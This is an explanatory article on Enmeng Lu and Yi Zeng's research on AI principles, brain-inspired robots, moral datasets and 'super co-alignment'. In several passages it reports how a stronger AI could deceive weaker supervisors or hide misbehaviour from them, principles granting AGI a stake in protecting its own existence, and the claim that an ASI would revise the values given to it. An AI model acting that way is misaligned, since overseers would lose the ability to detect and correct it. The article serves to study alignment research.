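# Enmeng Lu on AI ethics principles and long-term AI safety in China

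## Who is Enmeng Lu, and what does the research group do?

Enmeng Lu is an AI researcher in Beijing who works on AI ethics, AI governance and brain-inspired robotics. Lu belongs to the group of Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Since 2018 the two have written together about published lists of AI principles, how countries govern AI, and how people might one day share a society with machines more intelligent than they are. The group also builds robots and neural networks that imitate the brain, and its members regard this work as part of the solution to AI safety.

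Much of the group's writing is about very capable future AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) greatly exceeds humans in nearly all of it. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit human intentions and values. This gets harder once the system is more capable than the people supervising it, because they can no longer reliably judge what it does. *Redefining Superalignment* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Lu co-wrote, calls this harder task superalignment, a term borrowed from the American company OpenAI.

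### Lu's posts and Zeng's institutions

Lu's listed affiliations grew from one in 2022 to four by April 2025. *BrainCog* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists Lu only at the Research Center for Brain-inspired Intelligence at the Institute of Automation. *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion* (Zhao, Lu and Zeng, 2023) places Lu only in the institute's Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab, while Zeng is also listed at the Center for Long-term AI. *Redefining Superalignment* (April 2025) lists Lu at the lab, the Center for Long-term AI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment.

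Zeng connects these bodies. The Paris Peace Forum's speaker biography, *Zeng Yi*, lists Zeng as director of the lab and founding director of both the Center for Long-term AI and the Beijing Institute. The Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab's staff page, *Yi Zeng*, adds the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng founded inside the Institute of Automation. The tie to the Key Laboratory is looser. Zeng and Lu both list it as an affiliation on papers, as do people from Peking University, Beijing Normal University and a technology company, but neither biography names Zeng as its head. Because these bodies share so many staff, agreement between them is weak evidence that separate groups of experts have reached the same view.

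Lu's name does not appear on two well-known documents from this circle. The first, the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, is a set of 15 principles for the research, use and governance of AI, released on 25 May 2019. According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's page on the principles, Zeng was the lead drafter and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led the release. The last principle, on long-term planning, calls for continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

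The other is a survey of Chinese opinion on "strong AI", which covers both AGI and ASI. Zeng and Kang Sun collected 1,032 valid answers between May and July 2021 for *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. About 77% of respondents wanted strong AI developed, and about 68% thought it would pose an existential risk to humans, so many must have held both opinions. Zeng and Sun thank unnamed researchers at two of Zeng's centres for help with the design and analysis. Lu may have been one of them, but there is no evidence of this.

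### What the author lists reveal

The *Enmeng Lu* page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists 25 records from 2018 to 2025, or 20 separate works if preprints and their published versions are counted as one. Lu is not first author of any of them but is regularly second author, after Zeng, on the policy work: Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (LAIP), a platform for comparing sets of AI principles (three authors); the principles for symbiosis between natural life and "living" AI (three authors); and both 2025 papers about the AGILE Index, which scores countries' AI governance (17 and 13 authors).

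The technical papers have more authors. Lu is sixth of 19 on BrainCog, where the first five share first authorship. *Brain-inspired and Self-based Artificial Intelligence* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) has 20 authors and lists the first five, including Lu in fifth place, as equal contributors.

Author order is at best a rough guide to who contributed what. On the April 2025 title page of *Redefining Superalignment*, Lu is third of 14 authors and Zeng is last; in the version that dblp lists, Lu is fourth of 16 and Zeng is first. It is unlikely that anyone's share of the thinking changed that much. Signing a paper shows that a co-author is willing to support it publicly, but not who had the idea or whether that co-author would have put the point less strongly alone.

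Lu speaks in the first person in one place, *Meet the authors* (Zhao, Lu and Zeng, 2023), an interview in the journal *Patterns* that introduces Lu as a research engineer. Lu describes starting out in robotics and embedded systems, moving to AI to build better "brains" for robots, and then beginning to ask how smarter robots could live safely among people. Films also played a part, with *Bicentennial Man* inspiring hope and *2001: A Space Odyssey* raising the worry about losing control. In Lu's order of priority, robots must first be controllable by humans, then safe and ethical in their dealings with people, and only after that capable of moral judgment themselves.

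In the same interview, Zeng states a more ambitious long-term goal, "conscious living AIs with or beyond human-level intelligence" in a society shared with humans. Lu talks about safer robots and puts "self-aware" in quotation marks. This is probably little more than a difference of emphasis, because Lu has since co-signed papers that use Zeng's stronger language.

### Spiking neurons and BrainCog

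Most artificial neural networks pass numbers from unit to unit. In a spiking neural network, units communicate by brief pulses, as biological neurons do, and a unit that has not received enough input does not fire. The simplest model that Zeng and colleagues include in BrainCog is dV/dt = I. The neuron's membrane potential V rises at a rate equal to its input current I, and when V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets to zero. If the threshold is 1 and the input is 0.3 per millisecond, V reaches 0.9 after three milliseconds and the neuron fires during the fourth.

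Real neurons leak charge, and the next model includes this leak: τ dV/dt = −V + I, where the time constant τ sets how slowly the charge drains. With τ = 5 milliseconds and I = 1.5, each one-millisecond step adds (I − V)/5. The first step adds 0.3 as before, but later steps add less and less. V runs 0.30, 0.54, 0.73, 0.89, 1.01, and the neuron fires in the fifth millisecond. If the input is doubled to 3, it fires in the second. With an input of 0.9, it never fires, because V levels off at 0.9.

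The timing of pulses also drives learning. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, one of BrainCog's learning rules, works without giving the network the right answers. It strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it when the sending neuron fires shortly after. The effect fades exponentially as the gap grows. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a 40-millisecond gap produces less than a quarter of the change that a 10-millisecond gap does.

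BrainCog packages these parts as open-source software on top of PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library. It supplies neuron models of increasing biological detail, learning rules, and methods for turning data into pulses. It also has ready-made circuits corresponding to 28 areas of the mammalian brain, which users can combine for perception, decision-making, motor control, reasoning and social cognition. Zeng and colleagues built it because they found that biologically faithful simulators could not handle hard AI tasks, while the tools that could handle them borrowed little from the brain. BrainCog addresses this partly by compromise, since it also offers training methods from mainstream deep learning. Its showcase tasks, such as the game Flappy Bird and drone flight, are small by the standards of current AI.

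### The robot and the rubber hand

In the rubber hand illusion, which the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described in 1998, a person watches a rubber hand while their own hand is hidden. An experimenter strokes both at once, and the person comes to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. In the rubber-hand paper, which Lu co-wrote, Zhao and colleagues set out to build a neural network that reproduces the illusion. They adapted a version of the experiment that other researchers had run on macaques and humans. That version relies on sight and proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, so the robot needed no touch sensors.

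The robot was an iCub, a humanoid research model. It first learned, without labels, how movement and sight go together by watching its own hand move at random. Then the team put a tablet between its eye and its hand. A camera on the back of the tablet filmed the hand, software rotated the picture by up to 45°, and the robot saw only the rotated hand on the screen while it tried to point at a target. The pointing error, called "proprioceptive drift", would be zero if the robot relied on proprioception alone and would equal the full angle of rotation if it treated the picture as its real hand.

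When the picture was turned by 12°, the robot's estimate drifted by the full 12°. At 30° it drifted by 24°, and at 45° it didn't drift at all, and the robot ignored the picture. Zhao and colleagues say the robot relied mainly on proprioception in the middle range, which is odd because the estimate at 30° was four fifths of the way towards the picture. But vision clearly loses influence as the conflict grows, until it has none. In the macaque and human data, drift similarly rises at first, then levels off or falls once the angle passes about 20°.

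The drop to zero follows from how the network handles angles. Each neuron responds most strongly to one angle and more weakly to nearby angles. When the seen and felt positions are close, the two groups of active neurons overlap, and a region representing the brain's temporo-parietal junction merges them into a single peak. When the positions are far apart, two peaks remain, and both reach a second region, which represents the anterior insula. Training has made the direct inputs from sight and proprioception inhibitory there, and the visual input inhibits more strongly, so the proprioceptive peak ends up stronger than the visual one.

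In further tests in simulation, delaying the picture by 100 milliseconds weakened the illusion. A delay of 500 milliseconds eliminated it, as did showing a hand that looked nothing like the robot's own. The illusion also disappeared when the team removed the network's connections into the first region. When they removed those into the second, the simulated robot relied on vision at most angles. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the illusion depends on both regions.

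The evidence supports that conclusion better for the model than for the brain. The team chose the regions and fixed five of the seven sets of connections by hand, and the network learned the other two. They call it a spiking network, but its equations track each neuron's average firing rate rather than individual pulses. The experiment also measures pointing, whereas a person under the illusion can report that the hand feels like their own. The statement that the robot "thinks" a hand belongs to it is an interpretation of which model neurons fire.

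In the interview with Zhao and colleagues, the interviewer asked what this work has to do with ethics. Lu answered that before a robot can learn not to cause harm, it has to represent its own body, tell it apart from other people's, and have some understanding of what harm to a body is. Lu's example is Baymax, the inflatable robot in the film *Big Hero 6*, which knocks books off a table because it misjudges its own width. The point is hard to dispute when applied to collisions, but going from avoiding collisions to being concerned about someone else's injury is a much larger step, and the rubber-hand experiment does not test it.

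### The argument that thinking needs a self

The group argues for that longer step in *Brain-inspired and Self-based Artificial Intelligence*, which Zeng and colleagues posted in February 2024 and revised in June 2025. They start with Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its conversation. They contrast it with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating symbols and gives correct answers, well enough to pass for a speaker, without understanding them. They take from Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" the idea that awareness of one's own thoughts is crucial to self-consciousness. They argue that current AI processes information without any such self and therefore does not really think, and that no machine built without a self ever will.

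Their remedy is a hierarchy of self numbered from 0 to 4. Level 0 is perception and learning. Level 1, the bodily self, is a model of the agent's own body, and the rubber-hand work belongs here. At level 2, the autonomous self, the agent explores and learns what its own actions cause. At level 3, the social self, it distinguishes itself from others, works out what they believe and shares their feelings. Zeng and colleagues expect morality to emerge at this level. Level 4, the conceptual self, holds an identity, values and a life story. Higher levels supervise lower ones, which is supposed to turn information processing into understanding.

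The group has working demonstrations of much of this. A Baxter robot recognised 40 objects by sight, sound and touch with 94% accuracy. Three identical robots moved in front of a mirror, and each identified its own reflection by comparing the movement it predicted with the movement it saw. In another demonstration, a robot inferred that a second robot, whose view had been blocked, held a false belief about which box a toy was in. Simulated agents abandoned their own task to rescue a distressed companion. Zeng and colleagues describe the components of a conceptual self but report no system that has them.

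The philosophy is weaker than the engineering. Searle meant the Chinese Room argument to apply to every computer program. In 1980 he considered a program that simulates a brain neuron by neuron and another that controls a robot body, and he held that neither would understand anything. If the argument counts against today's AI, it also counts against a simulated spiking network. Descartes doesn't support the hierarchy well either, since he thought he could doubt that he had a body while being certain that he was thinking, and the hierarchy puts the body near the bottom, as a foundation for the rest. The evidence is also a problem, because mirror tests and false-belief tests are tests of behaviour. Someone who denies that good conversation shows thought needs to explain why touching the right spot in front of a mirror shows a self.

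Even so, a robot that models its own body and other agents' beliefs may behave more safely than one that doesn't, and researchers can test this without settling what thinking is. The result could go either way, because a system that is good at inferring what others believe can use that skill to deceive the people overseeing it, as Zhao and colleagues themselves warn in *Redefining Superalignment*.

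## Which values do AI principles share, and how can values be turned into training data?

From 2016, companies, professional bodies and public institutions published lists of the values they thought should guide AI. Many of the lists used the same words, but it was hard to tell how far they agreed. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), Zeng, Lu and Huangfu tried to measure the overlap by counting words. They also built the LAIP website so that others could search and compare the texts. Lu and Cunqing Huangfu, a colleague at the Institute of Automation, contributed equally to the paper.

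### How LAIP compares principles

The team collected 27 sets of principles: 13 from academia and non-profits, 4 from governments and 10 from industry. They left out technical standards and older rules for robots. They took mainly the headings from each set, with enough surrounding text to make them understandable.

They then chose ten topics and picked keywords for each by hand. The topics were humanity, collaboration, share, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and AGI/ASI. The keywords for "humanity" range from human rights to education, while "share" is mostly about equality.

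Different authors use different words for the same idea, so the team expanded the keyword lists with word2vec. This technique turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The team used vectors that Google had produced from news articles, and compared them by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. Suppose vectors had only two numbers each, and "fairness" was (3, 4), "unfair" was (4, 3) and "engine" was (4, −3). All three have length 5. The similarity of "fairness" and "unfair" is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and that of "fairness" and "engine" is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Words with opposite meanings can have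 similar vectors because people use them in similar sentences. This is not a problem here, since a text that condemns unfairness is also about fairness.

For each keyword, the team ranked other words by similarity and read down the list until they met one that obviously meant something else. They dropped that word and everything below it, so a human judgement set the cut-off rather than a fixed number. They also added some phrases by hand. The last step was to work out each set's topic coverage:

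topic coverage = (topics mentioned at least once / 10) × 100%

The principles of the German software company SAP did not mention three of the ten topics (share, accountability and AGI/ASI), so they scored 70%. The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles (HAIP) mentioned eight and scored 80%. When the team ranked the sets of principles by keywords instead, SAP came 10th and HAIP 16th, because HAIP covered many topics in little detail.

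One set of principles covered all ten topics. Most did not mention AGI or ASI. Companies wrote more about collaboration than other publishers did, and less about privacy and security. Governments wrote more about security, but mentioned accountability significantly less than academia did. Zeng and colleagues suggest that companies may avoid privacy and security because these subjects are sensitive for them.

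The team drew three recommendations from this. First, academia and industry should pay more attention to safety, which, in their view, many AI companies had not taken seriously. Second, people who write AI principles should plan for AGI and ASI well in advance. Third, principles should move from "human-centered" design to "harmonious" design, which regards both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems". Lu and Zeng later developed this idea much further.

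### What the word counts can support

The advice about AGI and ASI has the best support, because most of the texts did not raise the subject. The advice about safety has less support, because how often a company mentions safety doesn't reliably show how much it does about it. The call for harmonious design doesn't come from the counts, since none of the ten topics measures harmony.

Topic coverage records mentions rather than commitments, so a set of principles that brought up superintelligence only to dismiss it would score the same as one that planned for it. Counting keywords also misses direct disagreement. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence wrote that AI must follow its guidelines in order to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". The engineers' association IEEE recommended that, for the foreseeable future, AI should always be subordinate to human judgement. These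 are opposite attitudes to the question that Zeng and Lu care about most.

Some words also have more than one meaning. Zeng and colleagues give the example of "race", which relates to collaboration in a warning about an arms race but to fairness in a list of grounds for discrimination. They also caution that low coverage may only reflect a different emphasis, which is a good reason not to treat the rankings as measures of quality.

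The finding about governments and accountability is the weakest. Of the four government texts, two came from the same Japanese ministry, one from a committee of the UK's House of Lords, which is part of the legislature, and one from an advisory group to the European Commission. The other categories are loose too. For example, the team grouped the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, with academia and non-profits. Comparing three kinds of publisher on ten topics allows 30 comparisons. At the 5% significance level the team used, one or two would look significant by chance even if the publishers did not differ, and the team reports no correction for this.

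HAIP raises a different problem, because Zeng and colleagues appear to have written it themselves. The LAIP paper's reference list places HAIP on an Institute of Automation website, and the slide presentation *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020) gives a personal home page for Zeng on the same site. HAIP is also the only Chinese text among the 27. Zeng and colleagues do not mention the connection. HAIP did not do especially well in their rankings, so there is little sign of favouritism, but the recommendation of "harmonious" principles shares its name with a text they probably wrote.

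### Other surveys and the later life of LAIP

Other researchers have surveyed AI principles by reading them and labelling their themes by hand. This avoids mistakes such as confusing an arms race with racial discrimination, though a second reader may draw the themes differently. The best-known comparison, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, found eight themes in 36 documents. These themes largely match LAIP's topics, but human control of technology is a separate theme in the Harvard survey and only a keyword under safety in LAIP. The Harvard survey also has no theme for AGI or ASI.

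The philosopher Ravit Dotan compared five such surveys. Dotan (2021), in *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles*, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022) later reprinted, included LAIP, the Harvard survey, and surveys by Anna Jobin and colleagues and by Thilo Hagendorff. The last three reported how many of their documents contained each theme:

| Survey | Documents | Fairness | Privacy | Transparency | Accountability or responsibility |
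| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 100% | 97% | 94% | 97% |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 82% | 82% | 73% | 77% |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 81% | 56% | 87% | 71% |

All four themes are common in every survey, so the overlap that LAIP found is not just a product of its keywords. But privacy is nearly universal in one survey and appears in little more than half the documents in another, so the results depend heavily on which documents are chosen and what counts as a mention. Jobin and colleagues also found that documents naming the same principle differed on what it meant and how to put it into practice.

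Dotan concludes that researchers are unlikely to find one core set of principles. Even if they did, adopting it everywhere could worsen power imbalances, because most of the documents came from North America and Europe and most of their authors were men. Zeng and Lu had already argued against choosing a single list, but their reason was that the lists complement one another.

LAIP kept growing, and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* page describes tools for comparing texts by keyword, topic and paragraph. By the end of October 2020, Zeng counted at least 76 sets of principles worldwide and reported that none covered more than 70% of the "finer topics". Two years earlier, one set had covered every topic. This does not necessarily mean the principles became narrower, because a coverage score depends on the list of topics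 as much as on the text, and any text will cover less of a longer and more detailed list.

Ammar Younas, a philosopher at another institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has since used LAIP to argue that cultures are converging. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025), he identifies ten values, including fairness, privacy, sustainability and human dignity, that recur across the more than 100 frameworks then in the database. In his view, cultures produce ethics together through contact. Each may arrive at fairness differently, through individual rights, Confucian harmony or divine justice.

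LAIP gives this only modest support. Younas describes the method as an "interpretive reading" of LAIP's keywords, not a new count of the texts. Zeng and Lu's team chose those keywords to find common topics, so it is no surprise that they show some. Younas also notes that many frameworks refer to or echo each other. That could reflect the dialogue between cultures that Younas has in mind or organisations copying a standard vocabulary, and the two would look the same in a list of keywords. Even authors who share the keyword "fairness" may want an AI system to do quite different things if one means equity and another means social harmony.

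### STREAM: asking people to judge actions

To train a model on a value like fairness, developers need examples of particular situations and of what people think about them. Lu has worked on two projects that try to supply such examples for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

*STREAM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes an online platform where volunteers judge everyday actions. Lu's role is unusually well documented. Yuwei Wang, Lu and Zeng contributed equally, designed the study and wrote the paper. Lu also helped build the platform and run the experiment.

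Each STREAM scenario consists of a situation and an action. The team gave a language model moral values and asked it for actions that followed or broke them. People then screened the results. Ethics experts wrote other scenarios, and users can submit their own. For each scenario, a volunteer decides whether the action is moral, immoral, ambiguous or unrelated to morality, then rates how strongly they hold that view and how certain they are. The platform also records age, gender, country, education and religion, so that researchers can compare groups.

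In one scenario, a classic from moral psychology, Heinz steals medicine to save his wife because he cannot afford it. Of the four sample answers the paper prints, one is "moral", one is "immoral" and two are "ambiguous". In another scenario, a delivery worker stops to put out a burning electric bicycle and delivers the food late. All five sample answers are "moral".

At the time of the paper, 51 people had made 12,498 judgements, an average of about 245 each. To test language models, the team chose 120 scenarios and used only the 1,062 judgements from people in China aged 18 to 44 with at least a bachelor's degree, or about nine per scenario. The most common answer to each scenario became the human baseline. The team put each scenario to each model five times, in separate sessions, and used the model's most common answer.

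They compared people and models with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the pattern of paired answers departs from chance, n is the number of scenarios (120), and k is the number of possible answers (four). GPT-4 scored highest at 0.637, just ahead of Claude 2 at 0.623. The models date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

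Wang and colleagues interpret the scores as showing how closely each model matches human judgement, but Cramér's V measures association rather than agreement. A model that called every moral action immoral and every immoral action moral would score a perfect 1. Nothing suggests that GPT-4 did this, but the share of scenarios on which it gave the human answer would have been a better measure. The team also found that models sometimes contradicted people on questions where people were very certain, which is more worrying than disagreement over the Heinz dilemma.

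They also checked whether each model's answers were consistent. If a model answers "moral" three times, "immoral" once and "ambiguous" once about the same action, its stability score is 3 out of 5. The team also counts this as a direct conflict, because the model has called the action both moral and immoral. GPT-4 was the most stable, and larger versions of a model were generally more stable than smaller ones.

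STREAM is intended to reflect many cultures and how their judgements change over time, but the baseline in this test reflects the judgements of a small number of young, educated people in China. Using only the most popular answer also discards the data the platform collects on how much people disagree, so a scenario that splits people five to four counts the same as one on which all nine agree. Wang and colleagues propose using the data to fine-tune models and to train "moral classifiers" that match the values of a particular group, but they do not report having trained one.

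### CVC: starting from an official list

The Chinese Values Corpus starts from values that the Chinese state has already chosen. In *CVC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that the main English-language collections of moral rules reflect Western views and conflict with Chinese values on subjects such as guns, abortion and suicide. Lu is seventh of the nine authors.

Their framework begins with the 12 "core socialist values", which the state promotes through schools, media and policy. Four apply to the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four to society (freedom, equality, justice and rule of law) and four to the individual (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship). The team defines freedom as individual autonomy and choice "within the legal framework", and democracy as public participation in governance and social affairs. They derived 50 narrower values from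 these 12, using published literature and several rounds of expert consultation.

Wu and colleagues estimated that three older Chinese benchmarks covered 20%, 28% and 40% of the 50 values. This measure has the same weakness as LAIP's topic coverage, because any rival will look incomplete when researchers judge it against their own list.

The corpus consists of short rules, each containing a judgement and an action. For example, a news item about looted tombs near a village became the rule "Raiding ancient tombs is immoral behavior." The team gathered Chinese material from question-and-answer sites, online forums, the Communist Party's newspaper *People's Daily* and the party's study app Xuexi Qiangguo. Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese language model, extracted 190,678 rules from it. The team also filtered the two American collections it had criticised, Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus,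 and kept 71,411 of their rules, which made up more than a quarter of the initial Chinese corpus.

Forty people with backgrounds in AI or philosophy checked 36,000 rules, about one in seven. They removed 1,980 as irrelevant and judged that 204 conflicted with the framework. Qwen then checked the rest, using human decisions as examples, and the final corpus has 257,609 rules. CVC's reviewers correct disagreement, whereas STREAM records it. For example, the reviewers' instructions include a rule that approves of proposing ideas about how to compensate surrogate mothers, which the model answer replaces with "Surrogacy is illegal and seriously violates ethical principles."

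To test whether the corpus reflects Chinese opinion, the team wrote 170 scenarios on six sensitive themes. Each scenario offered one option based on a CVC rule and one based on a contrasting rule from the American collections. Five Chinese annotators, who did not know where the options came from, each chose CVC's at least 87.5% of the time overall. Seven language models also chose CVC's options more often overall, but their average fell to 57.1% on politics. The annotators averaged 86% on politics, though one scored 68%.

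Because the team picked rules that clashed, the results don't show how often Chinese and American rules disagree in general. Five people are also too few to represent a country. Models from various developers agreed with CVC on most themes and diverged from it most on politics, where official Chinese values are the most distinctive. This suggests that much of CVC's content is not distinctively Chinese.

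The team also used the corpus to generate moral dilemmas. They looked for pairs of rules on similar subjects (a cosine similarity above 0.5) that a language model rated as probably contradictory. This produced 80,901 pairs, and Qwen wrote five dilemmas for each, or 404,505 in all. When 17 models answered a sample of 10,998, at least two models disagreed on 7,191 of them, about 65%. A share that high doesn't require individual models to differ often. If each of the 17 independently departed from a common answer only 6% of the time, at least one would do so on about 65% of the dilemmas.

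In a later revision, in which they renamed the corpus C-VARC, Wu and colleagues used it to train models. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write 5,000 user questions from abstract value labels such as "integrity", and another 5,000 from the same labels plus a specific rule. DeepSeek then answered each question without seeing the label or the rule. The team trained two small models on each set and scored them on CMoralEval, a Chinese benchmark of moral questions:

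| Model | Before training | Value labels only | Labels plus rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.50% | 83.12% | 86.09% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.89% | 53.13% | 65.95% |

The rules helped both models. The team emphasises the gap between training with the rules and training on labels alone, which is 2.97 points for Qwen and 12.82 for Llama. Most of the Llama gap arises because training on labels alone made that model much worse. The rules raised Llama's score by about 3 points over the untrained model, and scores varied by about 2.5 points between training runs.

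It is also unclear whether the models learned CVC's values. The rules shaped only the questions, and DeepSeek's answers reflected whatever values it already had. Showing DeepSeek the rule while it answered brought no consistent benefit. The questions written from rules were more varied, which may explain the gain, though Wu and colleagues say they have not established this. CMoralEval is also an awkward choice of benchmark, because they estimate that it covers 28% of their 50 values and had criticised it for relying on American rules.

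The first version of the paper said that the tests confirmed the corpus's "universality" and its fit with Chinese values. The more cautious revision says that the corpus does not represent all the values or individual preferences in Chinese society, and that the annotators' and models' choices are not a standard of what is right.

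## How do Lu and co-authors think humans and superintelligent AI should live together?

Zeng and Lu called for "harmonious" AI principles in 2018 but did not say what harmony with a superintelligent machine would involve. Five years later, they and Kang Sun gave an answer in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023), which sets out rules for a "sustainable symbiotic society" of humans, animals, plants and AI that the three drafters regard as alive. The drafters' biographies also list Lu as a main contributor to the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles, although Lu's name is not on that earlier document.

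### The symbiosis principles

The drafters regard today's AI systems as lifeless tools, which they call "machine intelligence", but say that AGI and ASI "have life". They offer no test for life and no argument that human-level ability brings it, so AGI and ASI are alive by definition. Their future society has five kinds of intelligent life: ordinary humans, humans with technology such as brain implants, digital copies of humans, AGI and ASI.

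There are 22 principles, of which 11 are for AGI and ASI, 6 for humans and 5 for everyone. Several of the duties come in pairs:

| Subject | AGI and ASI should | Humans should |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | Match or surpass humans in empathy and altruism | Not do to other kinds of life what they would not want done to themselves |
| Privacy | Not use or share private information without explicit consent | Respect the privacy of AI that poses no actual challenge to human safety |
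| Existence | Protect their own existence without endangering humans or other intelligent beings | Not threaten the survival of AGI and ASI as groups, unless they pose an extreme existential risk |
| Law | Obey human laws and other constraints | Write new laws for a society with several kinds of members |

Other duties apply to only one side. AGI and ASI must not harm humans or stand by while humans come to harm, which closely resembles the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They should also help people become augmented or digital humans if people explicitly need this. Because humans create the AI, they are responsible for checking it.

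The shared principles cover respect for autonomy, respect for different kinds of intelligence, cooperation, trust and care for the environment. AGI and ASI would help write the society's laws, and the more intelligent party would do more to make itself understood. When interests conflict, the two sides should reconcile them through "empathy and altruism". That is not much help in a real dispute, where each side may sincerely think the other should give way.

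The exceptions favour humans. AI loses its privacy when human safety is at stake, and humans may threaten the survival of AGI and ASI if human survival is in extreme danger. The drafters do not say who would decide whether the danger is real.

Lu and co-authors are hopeful about ASI partly because it would surpass humans in every cognitive ability and so, they think, probably in empathy and altruism too. This conflates ability with motive. A more intelligent system may well be better at understanding what someone feels, but that doesn't mean it will want to help. The group made much the same distinction in 2025.

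### The argument for super co-alignment

In *Redefining Superalignment*, Zhao and colleagues, including Lu, propose that humans and superintelligent AI should shape their values together. They call this "super co-alignment". Their case is spread over several sections, but it can be put as six premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers align current models partly by having people judge their answers. People could not judge an ASI's answers well enough for this to work.
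2. Weaker AI can help to supervise stronger AI. In one experiment, a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 and recovered much of GPT-4's capability. But a stronger model may deceive its weaker supervisor without the supervisor noticing.
3. Human values vary and change, and an ASI would be able and willing to revise the values people gave it. Values imposed in one direction will therefore not last.
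4. An AI that understood itself and cared about others would have its own reasons to act well, even in situations its supervisors had not foreseen.
5. Such an AI could still misuse what it understands about people, or settle a moral dilemma differently from how people would want, so it also needs limits from outside.
6. Developers can establish both kinds of safeguard only while AI is still controllable.

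They conclude that developers should start combining external oversight with intrinsic alignment now, and that humans, AGI and ASI should eventually design their shared values together.

External oversight means evaluating, correcting and limiting an AI system from outside. Automated tools would search for cases where the system departs from human values, diagnose the cause and suggest a correction. Humans would make the final decision. Developers would also keep adjusting the safeguards as the system became more capable and human norms changed.

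Intrinsic alignment is supposed to come from the system's model of itself and its empathy for others. It starts with the lower levels of the group's hierarchy of self, which cover the agent's own body and the effects of its actions. Empathy builds on these levels, followed by moral intuition and then moral reasoning. Zhao and colleagues take this order from an account of how morality evolved in mammals, in which care for offspring gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. They compare training current AI to teaching a child, and hope that an AI that learns empathy early will keep it when humans are the weaker party.

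Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, shows why they want both parts. An AI can use it to help or to deceive, depending on its motives. *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022), an earlier paper Lu worked on, describes simulated agents that notice when another agent's false belief is leading it into danger, and rescue it. But an AI can also use this ability to work out what its supervisor has failed to notice, and hide its misbehaviour there. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that language models can already create false beliefs in others.

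### Experiment one: sharing another agent's distress

Zhao and colleagues cite two experiments as early support for intrinsic alignment, and Lu co-authored both. In the first, *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (2024), Zhao, Feng and colleagues tried to make an agent share another's feelings. Lu is sixth of the eight authors.

The agent lives in a small grid world and has a spiking neural network with about 16,000 parameters. It first learns that when it is in distress, its colour changes from green to red. Later, seeing another agent turn red activates the same "distress" neurons, which suppress a simulated dopamine signal. If the first agent reaches a rescue point, the other turns green again and dopamine recovers. The network learns from this reward:

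reward = reward for own task + 30 × (S − P)

S is how fast the dopamine neurons fire, and P is the firing rate the network predicted. Suppose P is 0.2 and a rescue raises S to 0.6. The empathy part is then 30 × 0.4 = 12, which is more than the 10 points the agent gets for reaching its own goal. P moves a fifth of the way towards S each time, so it rises to 0.28, and the same rescue would be worth 9.6 next time.

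The team varied the agent's empathy by inhibiting some of its distress neurons. At 95% empathy, the trained agent helped in every episode, even though it lost a point for each extra step. At 70% it helped in five to nine episodes out of ten, at 45% in three to six, and at 20% or below it never helped. Zhao and colleagues point out that more empathetic people are more altruistic. The agent's resemblance to people is weak evidence that the model works like a brain, because the team built it so that more empathy produces a larger reward for helping.

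They also ran a game with three agents and ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gives every agent 6 points, but the agent that clears it loses 4, so each agent gains more when another does the clearing. Agents with full empathy cleared about 8.5 drifts on average. Agents trained with DQN, a standard method for learning from rewards, cleared 4.28, and agents with a different kind of empathy cleared 4.59. Agents designed to avoid unequal rewards cleared 6.2, and agents trained on shared rewards cleared 6.71.

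However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of empathy. With empathy set to zero, the team's model cleared only about 0.3 drifts, far fewer than ordinary DQN, which also has no empathy, so the two systems must differ in other ways that affect the result.

In the most useful test, another agent faked distress half the time. Over ten trials, the empathetic agent made 124 real rescues and 63 needless ones, and reached its own goal only four times. When the team had it check whether the other agent's surroundings were dangerous, it was never fooled and reached its goal in all ten trials. The team acknowledges that this deception was crude and that more sophisticated deception would be harder to counter. Still, the test shows that an AI is easy to exploit if it shares others' feelings without checking the facts.

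### Experiment two: smashing the vat

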